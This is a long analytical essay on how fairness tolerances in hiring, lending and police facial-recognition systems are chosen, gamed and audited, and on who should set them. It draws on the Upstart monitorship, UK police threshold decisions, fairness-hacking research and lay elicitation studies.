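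Employers have good reason to want a hiring tool that passes a test of its selection rates, because defending a hiring practice in court is expensive even if they win. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers often build a model, test its selection rates, remove information that contributes to a large gap between groups, then rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This may be an honest attempt to prevent discrimination, but it also makes it harder for a rejected applicant to bring a case.

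A model can pass a test for equal selection rates without picking the right people. A model that chose at random would pass, since it would select about the same share of every group. A screening tool can also let through 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women while giving most of its highest scores to men. If recruiters then interview people in order of score and stop after twenty, most of the people they interview will be men.

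The employer gains legal safety, but it may hire worse workers, and qualified applicants lose jobs. *Creating New Tools to Help Build Nondiscriminatory Algorithms*, Chambers's 2024 review of the article for Jotwell, calls this a "lose-lose situation". All of this can happen without bad intentions, because software that maximizes accuracy within a limit tends to end up exactly at the limit.

Raghavan and Kim would keep tests that compare selection rates, but they object to relying on one number. Psychologists who design hiring tests have long used these comparisons alongside other evidence to decide whether to adjust or replace a hiring test. Biased records of who performed well can't distort the comparison, and making it puts pressure on firms to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps in selection rates. Raghavan and Kim's objection is an argument about incentives, and they don't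 measure how many firms aim just inside a limit.

A partial example comes from Upstart, a platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans. The White House criticized Upstart's offers to fictional graduates in its Blueprint. In December 2020 Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, that a law firm would monitor its lending model. The firm, Relman Colfax, described what followed in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

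The monitor advised Upstart to search for a less discriminatory model whenever a group's approval rate fell below 90% of the comparison group's rate, and Upstart agreed. But it planned to use its newest search method, which it considered better at reducing disparities, when the figure fell below 80%. Between 80% and 90%, it would use an older method unless the model was also overestimating the group's risk of default. Upstart cited its operating costs as the reason. The company goes beyond bare compliance by searching above 80%, but a group at 79% can get a more advanced search than a group at 81%.

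### Choosing after seeing the results

If a bank measures a gap of 0.08 and then announces a tolerance of 0.10, the tolerance does not require the bank to change anything. This is similar to p-hacking, in which scientists try many analyses and report the one that gives the desired result. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) applies the idea to fairness tests, where people can choose which groups to compare or which measure to report.

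Researchers trained a model on US survey data to predict how much health care people would use, then calculated 12 measures of its fairness by race. Four indicated a bias against white people and eight indicated a bias against Black people. Someone could therefore support either conclusion with a correct figure by reporting only one measure.

Comparing many groups will also make some gaps look significant by chance, and the data contained 134 yes-or-no characteristics. The racial gap in equal opportunity was 12.1 percentage points, which was statistically significant on its own but not after a correction for 134 comparisons. The 8.4-point racial gap in selection rates was significant with or without the correction. Such corrections prevent false alarms, but they also make real gaps easier to dismiss. That correction seems excessive for race, which most auditors would plan to examine from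 the start.

Intentional misuse is hard to prove. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to get a medium or high risk score from COMPAS. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. Meding and Hagendorff call this arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but say they can't claim that either side did it intentionally.

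Misuse can also be accidental, as Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) show in *D-Hacking* using mortgage records from Boston. They trained four kinds of model to keep selection rates similar for men and women, repeating the process with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. One kind of model had an average gap of about 20 percentage points, roughly twice as large as the others. In its best run, however, its gap was 6.7 points, smaller than that of any other model in the same run. A developer who tested only once could have picked the model that was least fair on average, believing it was the fairest. This kind of luck benefits firms that don't want to pay for a longer search or give up accuracy, while applicants are subject to the larger gap.

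Both papers give demonstrations, and neither documents a company that did this on purpose. Meding and Hagendorff also say that choosing a trade-off between accuracy and fairness isn't fairness hacking in their sense, so applying the idea to tolerances extends it. The extension seems reasonable, since people can also choose a tolerance once they know the results. A firm misleads people if it chooses a tolerance this way and then presents it as a standard set beforehand, though looking at the results first isn't wrong in itself.

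British police changed a setting in their face-matching software because they disliked its results. Police forces use the software to compare pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Its match threshold determines how similar two faces must be before it reports a possible match. The threshold isn't a fairness tolerance, but raising it had a similar effect because it reduced the bias between groups.

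Wilding and Boffey (2025) report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition software was biased. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory had found that it was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

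Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, responded that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". But catching violent offenders is more than a convenience. Some of the lost matches were probably correct, although the two percentages don't show how many. The lower threshold hurts people whom the software wrongly suggests as suspects. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but the number of innocent people they had questioned is unknown.

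### Different settings for similar people

A bank with two branches could set a tolerance of 0.10 at one and 0.20 at the other, so the same applicant could get a loan at one branch but not the other. Using the same tolerance everywhere doesn't fully solve this. Suppose both branches use 0.10. In the north, the ordinary cut-off of 0.50 already keeps the gap between men and women within the limit. In the south, where the applicants are different, the software has to use cut-offs of 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women. A woman with a 45% chance of repaying gets a loan only in the south, and a man with a 55% chance gets one only in the north. If the bank used 0.50 at both branches to treat individuals alike, the southern branch would exceed the tolerance.

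A model's fairness gap can change when the model is used on a different applicant pool. Black and colleagues trained models on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and tested them on a more rural area nearby. One model's gap between men and women grew from 8.7 to 30.6 percentage points, while another's grew only from 1.1 to 2.7. Raghavan and Kim warn that a model with equal selection rates in New York may not have them in Atlanta, and that there may be no useful model that has equal rates in both cities. A firm that sells one model to many employers therefore can't promise all of them the same gap.

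Relman Colfax found that lenders also differ in how much accuracy they will give up, and that some set a fixed limit in advance, such as a 5% deterioration in performance. Upstart's partners share a single model, which every loan on the platform helps to train, according to Upstart's *No-action letter application* (2020). Upstart later proposed a programme with lower interest rates for disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood. Each partner would have decided whether to join, so the same borrower could have received the lower rate from one partner but not from another. The monitor and the advocacy groups declined to endorse the programme or work on it, without judging its merits.

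Police forces also differ in how they use live facial recognition, which scans faces in public places. Essex Police paused its use after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The Information Commissioner's Office mentions the pause in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that tests of a system used by two other forces found no significant differences between demographic groups at a match threshold of 0.6, on a scale from zero to one. A force that chose a lower threshold might get less equal results from the same software. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, doesn't monitor how forces use the technology, according to PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition*.

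None of these examples proves that two operators gave the same person different results because of a fairness setting. The harm is so far mostly theoretical, and how serious it would be depends on whether people can go elsewhere. Private lenders have always had different standards, and where many share one model, some variation in settings may even help, since a borrower refused by one lender still has a chance with another. A suspect can't choose a police force, so differences in settings between forces are much harder to justify, unless they reflect a difference in the local population or the seriousness of the crime.

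### Making a gap look approved

A stated tolerance can also provide moral cover. "Our gap is within tolerance" sounds as if someone with authority had reviewed the gap and accepted it, even if the speaker chose the tolerance. A testing procedure that looks thorough but rarely changes anything can provide the same cover, as Relman Colfax feared at Upstart.

The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants but no evidence that individual variables in the model were proxies for race. It also identified an alternative model that would have reduced the disparity. Upstart had updated its own model by then, so the monitor recommended a general method for choosing between models instead of that alternative. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two couldn't agree on how much accuracy Upstart should give up to reduce the disparity.

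The disagreement was partly statistical. Suppose Upstart's model is right about 80% of borrowers, but because of sampling error the true figure could be anywhere from 79% to 81%. Suppose also that an alternative with a smaller disparity is right about 79.5%. (These figures are invented, and Upstart actually measures how well its model predicts the cash flow from loans.) The monitor would accept the alternative because 79.5% is within the existing model's range of uncertainty. Upstart instead compares the two models directly. If it tests both on the same borrowers, sampling error affects them in much the same way, so it might establish with confidence that the alternative is worse by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

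Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether accuracy falls at all, but the monitor was asking whether it falls enough to matter in business. Upstart answered that its business depends on making the most accurate predictions possible, because its lenders and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor's own estimates of the business effects were mixed, though it found that a potential alternative predicted defaults alone, rather than defaults and early repayments together, practically as well as the existing model.

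The monitor worried mainly about the standard itself. Developers tune the existing model for accuracy, so alternatives usually score a little lower. A lender that rejects every measurable loss of accuracy will therefore "rarely if ever" adopt one, and its testing risks becoming "window-dressing". *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that some effort will almost certainly turn up an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. If so, even Upstart's standard would leave room for improvement. Upstart said its approach could reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor didn't verify this.

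Upstart gave outsiders unusual access to its model and data, and the monitor conceded that a court might accept the company's standard, so it would be unfair to call this deception. The case shows how a lender can search for fairer models in good faith and still reject most of them because of the rule it uses. Black applicants bear most of the risk if the rule is too strict, while lenders and investors bear most of it if the rule is too lax. A formal procedure plausibly also makes people more comfortable with the remaining gap, but the case doesn't test this.

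A shared system also makes it less clear who is responsible for its decisions. Upstart can point to what its lenders and investors demand, and a lender can point out that it didn't build the model. In a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called lower approval rates for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities". These statements may all be true, but together they leave a rejected applicant with nobody to hold responsible.

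The police case involves even more parties. The Home Office bought the software from Cognitec, the police chiefs' council set the threshold, individual forces pressed for a lower one, and officers check the matches. In its *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests, the Home Office acknowledged bias in "a limited set of circumstances" and relied on the officers' checks to protect the public. But police inspectors later found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that some made too few further enquiries before acting on one. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article on the inspection, adds that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

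### Whether a fixed or hidden setting is safer

Defenders of adjustable tolerances can reply that people abuse fixed and hidden settings too. A developer can build a loose tolerance into the software that no user can tighten. The police chiefs could reduce the bias for a month only because they could change the threshold.

Secrecy made matters worse. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. Ministers had known about the bias since October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of parliamentary answers, but the ICO, the data protection regulator, found out more than a year later. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

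The reply answers two of the four worries well. A developer can pick a flattering measure or test even if the tolerance is fixed at zero, and firms can aim just inside any known limit, including the four-fifths rule, which no user can change. The reply works less well when a user wants to loosen an inconvenient limit. If the stricter threshold had been built into the police software, forces would have needed a new version to remove it, and somebody would probably have had to explain why. A fixed setting therefore protects people only if it is strict, and exposes them to more unfairness if it is loose.

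Whether outsiders can see the setting may matter more than whether users can change it. Upstart's critics can argue about its standard because the company let a monitor publish its disagreements. The public learned that the police had gone back to the lower threshold only after journalists saw internal documents.

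## Who should hold the control

A bank or an employer can set the fairness tolerance simply because it has the software. A regulator, a panel of experts or the affected people could set it instead, and there are serious arguments for and against each.

### The bank and the regulator

The best argument for letting the bank decide is that it knows its own business and bears the losses from its mistakes. Fan and colleagues distinguish private users such as banks, which pursue profit, from a social planner, who is responsible for fairness across society. A fairness limit can make a bank turn away more people who would have repaid, and so lose their business. Fan and colleagues expect an established bank with many customers to absorb this loss easily, but a start-up might struggle. They also warn that regulation is likely to fail if a fairness limit greatly reduces efficiency.

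Their experiment with Taiwanese credit-card records gives an idea of the size of the loss. The last two rows show their two methods, both with a tolerance of 0.05:

| Limits on the model | Defaulters missed | Reliable payers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.8% |
| Cap on missed defaulters | 8.8% | 70.1% |
| Cap and fairness tolerance, more flexible method | 8.8% | 70.1% |
| Cap and fairness tolerance, simpler method | 8.1% | 71.9% |

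The cap on risk made the model flag twelve times as many reliable payers. Adding the fairness tolerance did not increase the share of reliable payers flagged with one method, but raised it by 1.8 percentage points with the other, which was also stricter about defaulters. The gap between men and women was fairly small in these records, so the loss could be larger elsewhere. The bank shares that loss with the reliable payers it refuses, who go without a credit card.

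The argument against letting the bank set the tolerance is that a tight tolerance reduces its profits, while a loose one harms applicants. If a lender discriminates out of prejudice, it can narrow the gap between groups without losing much money. But if group membership is correlated with something about applicants' risk that the lender can't observe, narrowing the gap may mean lending to more people who default. Fan and colleagues say that these two kinds of discrimination are hard to tell apart in practice. A bank that sets its own tolerance therefore has an incentive to believe that its gap comes from unobserved risk, because that would justify a looser tolerance.

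A regulator has no profit to protect and answers, at least indirectly, to the public. It can also hold competitors to the same limit, so that a bank that allows little unfairness doesn't lose business to one that allows more. Fan and colleagues leave the tolerance to regulation or social norms. They also considered having a planner write a formula for social welfare and look for the decisions that maximise it, but they think this would be very hard to put into practice because social preferences are difficult to measure.

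A limit is easier to enforce than a welfare formula, but a regulator needs much the same knowledge to choose it well. Any tolerance that changes decisions implies a weight on narrowing the gap, the λ in the formula for the cut-offs. If a regulator sets a tolerance of 0.05 for every bank, that weight is zero for a bank whose gap is already 0.03 and may be high for one whose gap would otherwise be 0.20. Regulators' policies also change with governments, as they recently have in the United States.

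The bank's knowledge is a good reason to let it choose a tighter tolerance than the regulator demands, but not a looser one. A start-up that can't survive under the limit could ask for an exception, but would have to show its figures.

### What experts can settle

Experts can calculate what each tolerance would do and find the Pareto frontier, which is the set of models that nobody can make fairer without making them less accurate. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) points out that this calculation identifies the best candidates but doesn't determine which one to use. The paper draws on the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle to make that choice. In most cases, the principle favours the option that leaves the worst-off people as well off as possible.

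The hiring example with one shared cut-off shows how much depends on the principle. Suppose that welfare is simply the number of people hired from a group:

| Aim | Tolerance chosen | Hired from A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Make the fewest errors | 0.3 | 6 and 3 |
| Do the most for the worse-off group | 0.1 | 8 and 7 |
| Make the selection rates equal | 0 | 1 and 1 |

The applicants, the model and the arithmetic are the same in every row. An expert can tell the firm that 0.1 is right if it cares most about the worse-off group, but a degree in statistics or philosophy doesn't give anyone the authority to decide that the firm should care most about that group. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* acknowledges that other accounts of justice would lead to other choices.

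Experts also disagree with each other. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, cite a study of lending in which data scientists preferred to compare groups, while loan specialists cared mainly about whether individuals were treated fairly. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, doubt that researchers alone should define fairness, citing evidence that many machine-learning practitioners are out of touch with the institutions that use their systems.

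### A political question

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong argues in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that choosing a fairness measure or a trade-off means choosing between competing values. The choice is therefore political, and whoever makes it owes the public a justification. If Wong is right, a bank has to give a refused applicant a reason for the amount of unfairness it tolerates, even if it calculated that tolerance correctly, and the reason has to make sense to people who don't share in the bank's profits.

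A fairness tolerance determines how far a company may treat women worse than men, or one race worse than another. Most societies already regard that as more than a private matter, which is a reason to involve the public even though companies make other choices between values, such as what interest to charge, without asking it. A more serious objection is that public decisions can be unfair too. If a loose tolerance harms a small minority and saves everyone else a little money, a majority might vote for it. Requiring whoever sets the tolerance to justify it gives some protection, because outnumbering a minority is a weak reason for harming it.

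*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) lists Wong among the writers who respond to conflicts between fairness measures by choosing some over others. The paper argues that the methods of algorithmic fairness need reform. On that view, a public debate about whether the tolerance should be 0.05 or 0.10 may start too late, after somebody has already decided what to measure.

Perhaps different people should decide about different kinds of unfairness. *Algorithmic Fairness*, a survey by Luo, Tang and colleagues (2024), sorts tolerance into three levels. The legal level allows no discrimination, such as a recruitment tool that favours men. The ethical level sets limits where the law is unclear, such as when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. The personal level is flexible and depends on what each person finds acceptable.

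The legal level is less strict than it sounds, because a law can forbid discrimination and still allow a gap that an employer can justify. The personal level has a more serious problem. Luo, Tang and colleagues take their examples of the personal level from recommender systems, which suggest films, news or products. A fan of a television series may or may not mind seeing it recommended repeatedly, and letting the fan decide seems reasonable, since the fan has to look at the recommendations.

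Even in recommendation systems, a user's tolerance for unfairness affects other people. The survey notes that rankings which favour popular items take business away from merchants whose goods rarely appear. A shopper who doesn't mind this is tolerating a harm that falls on the merchants. In lending, the person who sets the tolerance receives none of the unfair treatment. A bank manager who is comfortable with a gap of 0.10 has a preference about how the bank treats other people, which deserves much less deference than a preference about what to watch.

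### Asking people for a number

The people affected have the best claim to be heard, because they live with the result. They may also know things that a bank doesn't, such as why some reliable people have thin credit records. But their interests can conflict. A tighter tolerance may help women who apply for loans and hurt some of the men who apply. Some affected people are also hard to identify beforehand, such as the future victims of a defendant whom a court wrongly releases.

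Luo, Nakao and colleagues tested whether people with no background in AI could make these choices. They recruited 18 people, aged 18 to 47, and showed them a model that rated applicants in 1,000 German credit records as good or bad risks. In a one-hour session, each participant explored eight fairness measures, ranked their favourite three and moved sliders to set tolerances. One slider was for gaps between groups, such as men and women, another was for gaps between subgroups, such as young women and older men, and a third was for individual fairness, such as how often the model would give the same answer if the applicant's sex were different.

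The tolerances for gaps between groups ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points:

| Tolerance | Participants |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 15 to 20 | 3 |
| 30 | 1 |

The average was 9.3 points, and for subgroups it was 13 points. For individual fairness, the minimum score people wanted averaged 92%, where 100% is perfect. Only two of the 18 people chose the same three settings.

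More than half of the participants chose 5 or 10 points, the same round numbers that researchers use in technical papers. The participants had probably never seen those papers, so their choices may reflect how people use sliders more than what they consider fair. The researchers describe the average choice, 9.3 points, as stricter than the law expects. But the participants limited the difference between the two groups' approval rates, while the four-fifths rule limits the ratio, so 9.3 points is stricter only if the better-off group's approval rate is above about 46%.

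When participants explained their tolerances, some gave more than one reason:

| Reason | Participants |
|---|---|
| Perfection is impossible, so there should be some room | 10 |
| There should be no differences at all | 5 |
| Considering more characteristics at once calls for more leeway | 4 |
| More fairness means less accuracy | 1 |
| Different characteristics may need different limits | 1 |
| Start from the law, then adjust | 1 |

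The most common reason people gave supports a tolerance above zero but not any particular value, since it applies equally to 2 points and 30. The only person who mentioned losing accuracy set some of the loosest limits, 17 points for groups and 32 for subgroups, while the only person who mentioned the law set both limits at zero.

Seven people allowed larger gaps between subgroups than between groups, and only one did the opposite. Allowing larger subgroup gaps makes some sense, because a group's approval rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so the largest gap between subgroups can't be smaller than the gap between the groups. But a looser limit gives the worst-treated subgroup less protection.

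The participants then met in three teams to agree on a measure. One team voted, one argued until a side gave way, and one got stuck because members explained their favourites and nobody changed their mind. All three ended up with a combination of measures, comparing groups among people with similar jobs, savings or credit histories and also checking that changing an individual's sex or age didn't change the result. Demographic parity, which much of the technical work uses, was nobody's first choice.

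The teams didn't negotiate their tolerances, and a compromise on those would have been harder than one on measures. A lender can use two measures side by side, but if it applies limits of 2 and 30 points to the same gap, only the 2-point limit has any effect. It could use the average of 9.3 points, but nine of the 18 wanted a tighter limit than that, and an average isn't correct just because it lies in the middle.

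The study shows that laypeople can discuss fairness measures sensibly after an hour or two, although eight participants found the tool mentally demanding. The participants were few and mostly young, and none was waiting for a loan decision from this model, so people who were might have moved the sliders differently.

### Asking people about cases

People may find it easier to judge examples than to pick a percentage. Jung and colleagues showed 43 undergraduates pairs of defendants from the COMPAS records and asked whether the two should get the same prediction. Each student saw 50 random pairs, with details such as age, race and criminal record but not whether the defendants had reoffended. The students produced 1,432 constraints, or demands for equal treatment, covering about two-thirds of the pairs.

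For each student, the researchers then trained the most accurate model consistent with the student's judgments. The model was wrong about 32% of the time with no fairness constraints and 50% of the time with the most demanding ones, no better than a coin toss. For some students, the software could remove much of the unfairness they had identified while making only slightly more errors, but for others, every reduction in unfairness lowered accuracy about as much as mixing in random guesses would have.

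Students who demanded equal treatment for more pairs generally produced less accurate models (the correlation was 0.69), but which pairs they chose also affected accuracy. Among students with about 16 such pairs each, error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points, even though the researchers allowed predictions within a pair to differ by up to 0.3.

These error rates don't show which students had unreasonable views, because the COMPAS data record arrests, not crimes. A student who believes police watch minorities too closely might give less weight to a Black defendant's record, and the resulting model could look less accurate than it is.

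Asking about cases doesn't remove the need for a tolerance either. Jung and colleagues' method has two:

difference in predicted chances within a pair ≤ γ + excess for that pair

average excess over all pairs ≤ η

Suppose a student wants two defendants treated alike, and the model gives them chances of 80% and 50% of a favourable prediction. The difference is 0.3, so if the allowed difference, γ, is 0.1, the excess is 0.2. The software keeps the weighted average of these excesses below η, giving more weight to pairs that more people wanted treated alike. Someone has to choose γ and η, and in this study the researchers chose both.

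The choice matters because η lets the software select whose judgments to disregard. When Jung and colleagues treated all 43 students as a single panel, the model could keep full accuracy while violating the average constraint by about 25%. They conclude that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. Software that optimizes for accuracy will break those constraints first, so the model could end up following a panel's advice only where that advice makes little difference.

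Jung and colleagues say their results shouldn't guide policy on COMPAS, because the students weren't the people it affects. They suggest asking prisoners the same questions, but left this for later because prisoners are hard to reach. This problem is common in such research because undergraduates are often easier to recruit than the people with the most to lose.

### Where the public divides

Larger surveys show where people agree. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), 329 people judged which facts about a defendant an algorithm could fairly use in bail decisions. People on the left and the right ranked the facts in much the same order of fairness, but those on the left considered using an algorithm less fair whichever facts it used. The shared ranking is encouraging, but people who set a tolerance also have to agree on how much unfairness to allow.

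Srivastava et al. (2019) found that laypeople put accuracy ahead of equality between groups when the stakes were high. They may have supported looser tolerances, or they may have disliked achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. A survey would have to offer these as separate options to show which view people hold.

The largest of these studies, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025), asked 1,193 US residents about algorithms that recommend people for job interviews or release on bail. Some participants read about a "fair" algorithm that treated similar people alike whatever their group. Others read about one that favoured historically privileged groups, and others about an "affirmative" one that favoured groups with a history of discrimination. A comparison group learned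 nothing about whom the algorithm favoured.

People of all political views liked the fair algorithm and disliked the discriminatory one, which favoured the privileged. They disagreed about the affirmative algorithm. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the fair algorithm, while conservatives rated it as badly as the discriminatory one. In bail decisions, white participants viewed it less favourably than others did. Telling people beforehand that hiring or bail had a history of injustice made no measurable difference.

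Lima and colleagues' result is relevant to tolerances, although they didn't ask about them, because separate cut-offs favour a member of one group over someone with the same score from another, much as the affirmative algorithm did. People who agree that an algorithm should be fair may therefore still disagree about whether a tighter tolerance makes it fairer. But political views and race accounted for only about 2% or 3% of the variation in people's ratings, while the type of algorithm accounted for 14% to 24%.

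Lima and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different beliefs about who has suffered discrimination. White participants, who made up two-thirds of the sample in the bail study, were less likely to name racial minorities when asked which groups society had marginalised. If a poll with a similar sample set the tolerance for a bail algorithm, most votes would come from people less likely to see the harm the tolerance is meant to limit.

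## Safeguards that have been proposed

Only two of the main proposals for restraining fairness tolerances have been applied to real decisions. Some lenders limit how much accuracy they will give up and search for a fairer model within that limit, and Meta agreed with the US Justice Department on numerical targets for its housing advertisements. The others have mostly not been put into practice, although privacy researchers have tried one of them in their own field.

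### A cap on the tolerance

A regulator could set a maximum tolerance and let users choose any value below it. With a cap of 0.05, a bank could enter 0.03 but not 0.10. This would stop the bank from raising its tolerance above the cap when a stricter limit became expensive.

The freedom to choose a gap below the cap may have little value. Suppose three banks would have gaps of 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20 with no limit. Under a cap of 0.05, the first stays at 0.03 and the other two end up at 0.05, because their software maximizes accuracy and so uses the whole tolerance. The second bank might have reached 0.01 with almost no loss of accuracy, but nothing prompts it to check. A cap therefore works better if the regulator also makes each bank explain why its gap isn't smaller.

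The regulator also has to decide whether to cap the setting or the resulting gap. A setting is easy to check, but in Fan and colleagues' simulations the same tolerance of 0.10 produced average gaps from 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the method. A cap on the gap protects applicants better, but someone has to measure the gap and account for chance variation. The closest thing to a working cap is Meta's settlement, which covers only one company.

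### Publishing the number and the reason

A tolerance might not constrain a bank that chooses it after seeing its results. If the bank had to publish the tolerance and the fairness measure before seeing any results, along with who chose them and why, outsiders could at least check that the choice came first.

Privacy researchers have made a similar proposal for differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person in the data. A setting called epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. The limit is a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1, 20 when it is 3, and more than three million when it is 15. As with fairness tolerances, an organisation chooses the number and other people bear most of the harm if it is too high.

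For *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019), Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan interviewed people who run differential privacy systems and found no consensus on how to choose epsilon. They proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" where firms would disclose the epsilon values they use and related decisions. Practitioners could learn from each other, and comparisons between firms would put pressure on those with weak privacy protection.

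They also warned that epsilon is not enough by itself. A film service can apply the same epsilon to each film a person watches or to the person's whole viewing history, and only the second hides a long-standing taste for pornography. A published fairness tolerance is also not enough if the user doesn't say what it measures.

Progress has been slow. *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, from the Harvard-based project OpenDP, describes practitioners as still having little insight into each other's choices. OpenDP now runs a public registry that credits the 2019 proposal, and *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) examines what practitioners think of the idea. *We Need a Standard* (2025) mentions an earlier registry by Oblivious, but finds that organisations still often fail to communicate the unit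 of privacy, which determines whether the protection covers one film or a person's whole viewing history.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *A community-driven differential privacy deployment registry* (Altman, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a draft plan for a shared registry of differential privacy deployments. According to slides from the Privacy Public Policy Conference, a NIST-hosted version was due to launch around August 2026, but it is unclear whether NIST met that date.

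In a registry of fairness tolerances, a bank's 0.05 and an employer's 0.05 may have little in common, because a tolerance can apply to many measures, whereas epsilon in differential privacy has one mathematical definition. If the registry were voluntary, firms with embarrassing values could stay out of it. Publishing the values could also turn a popular one into a convention, as happened with the four-fifths rule, whether or not anybody had a good reason for choosing it.

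Tomar proposes a disclosure standard with nine fields for fairness audits, and shows why a percentage reported without context can mislead. When Tomar hid some people's race and sex from the fairness methods, the audit recommended a different method in 37.3% of comparisons. But rerunning the audit with complete data and a new random seed, which also changed the sample, altered the recommendation in 53.8% of comparisons. Tomar therefore wants auditors to publish such a baseline beside each rate, along with the list of models they considered. Tomar set the thresholds for what counted as an improvement or a harm before the analysis, and a user who sets a tolerance would have to do the same.

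### Limiting the loss of accuracy instead

A user can limit the loss of accuracy instead of the unfairness, and have the software find the smallest gap between groups within that limit. This is a search for a less discriminatory alternative, which can decide a US disparate-impact case. Because many models are about equally accurate, some legal scholars argue that companies should have to do this search before anyone sues.

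Dai and colleagues tested how far such a search could go on three public datasets: German Credit, Adult and Heritage Health, which contains patients' records. For each person, their method calculates how much reversing the decision would reduce accuracy and narrow the gap. It then reverses the decisions that narrow the gap most for the least loss of accuracy, until it has used up the allowance or closed the gap.

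| | German Credit | Adult | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 46,443 | 184,308 |
| Disadvantaged group | Women | Women | People over 60 |
| Accuracy lost in closing the gap in selection rates | 0.4 points | Slightly over 2 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Share of the allowance used by random models of any kind | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Share used by random linear models | About 40% | About 15% | About 2% |

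How much of the accuracy allowance a company uses depends on how it searches for a model. Random models of any kind use nearly all of it, but the linear models, which are closer to what a company would build, lost much less accuracy. The deliberate search uses the full allowance only while a gap remains. On German Credit, 0.4 points is enough to close the gap, so about four-fifths of a two-point allowance would be left unused. A loose accuracy allowance is therefore much less dangerous to applicants than a loose fairness tolerance, which the software uses in full to gain accuracy.

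Dai and colleagues advise companies to allow the largest loss of accuracy their business can accept, and to be prepared for the full loss. On the German Credit dataset, raising the allowed loss from 0.5 to 2 points increases the number of eligible models from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹. The advice is sensible, but these counts are weak evidence for it because they include every list of decisions that is accurate enough, however arbitrary.

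Companies may also have legal reasons to search for fairer models less directly, because scholars disagree about how far US law lets a developer use race or sex to reduce disparities while building a model. A more cautious developer could train many models without that information and use it only to choose among them. On the German Credit dataset, choosing the fairest of 40 random models with a two-point allowance would cut the gap by about 46%. On the Heritage Health dataset, random sampling from all possible models achieved little, although sampling only linear models worked better.

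Even a small allowance changes many individual decisions. With an allowance of two points, a random model reversed 12% of the decisions on German Credit, 7% on Adult and 5% on Heritage Health. When the deliberate search closed the gap on German Credit, it reversed 11.6% of the decisions about women and 3.3% of those about men. Dai and colleagues worry that disadvantaged groups may face more arbitrary decisions. But their search makes only changes that narrow the gap, so every change in the group with the lower selection rate turns a refusal into an approval. The applicants in the other group who lose an approval are the ones with a grievance.

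These results are probably optimistic, because the method calculates accuracy from a model's own estimated probabilities and reports the smallest gap for the same people it used to find that gap. A lender would need to repeat the test on new applicants.

Unlike most of the safeguards, this one is in use. Dai and colleagues note that some businesses, mostly financial institutions, already search for less discriminatory models, though the quality of the searches varies. It is still unsettled who sets the allowance. Upstart preferred to reject any measurable loss of accuracy, which amounts to an allowance of almost zero, and its monitor had no power to impose a larger one. Companies will have less reason to search if the US government keeps reducing its disparate-impact enforcement.

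### Auditing against a stated tolerance

Suppose a bank has a stated tolerance of 0.05, or five percentage points, and an auditor finds that it approved 54% of men and 46% of women in a sample of applications, a gap of eight points. If the sample contains 1,000 applications from each group, a standard calculation at 95% confidence puts the true gap at 4.3 points or more, so the bank may be within its tolerance. With 10,000 from each group, the lower bound rises to 6.8 points, and the auditor can say with some confidence that the bank has exceeded its limit.

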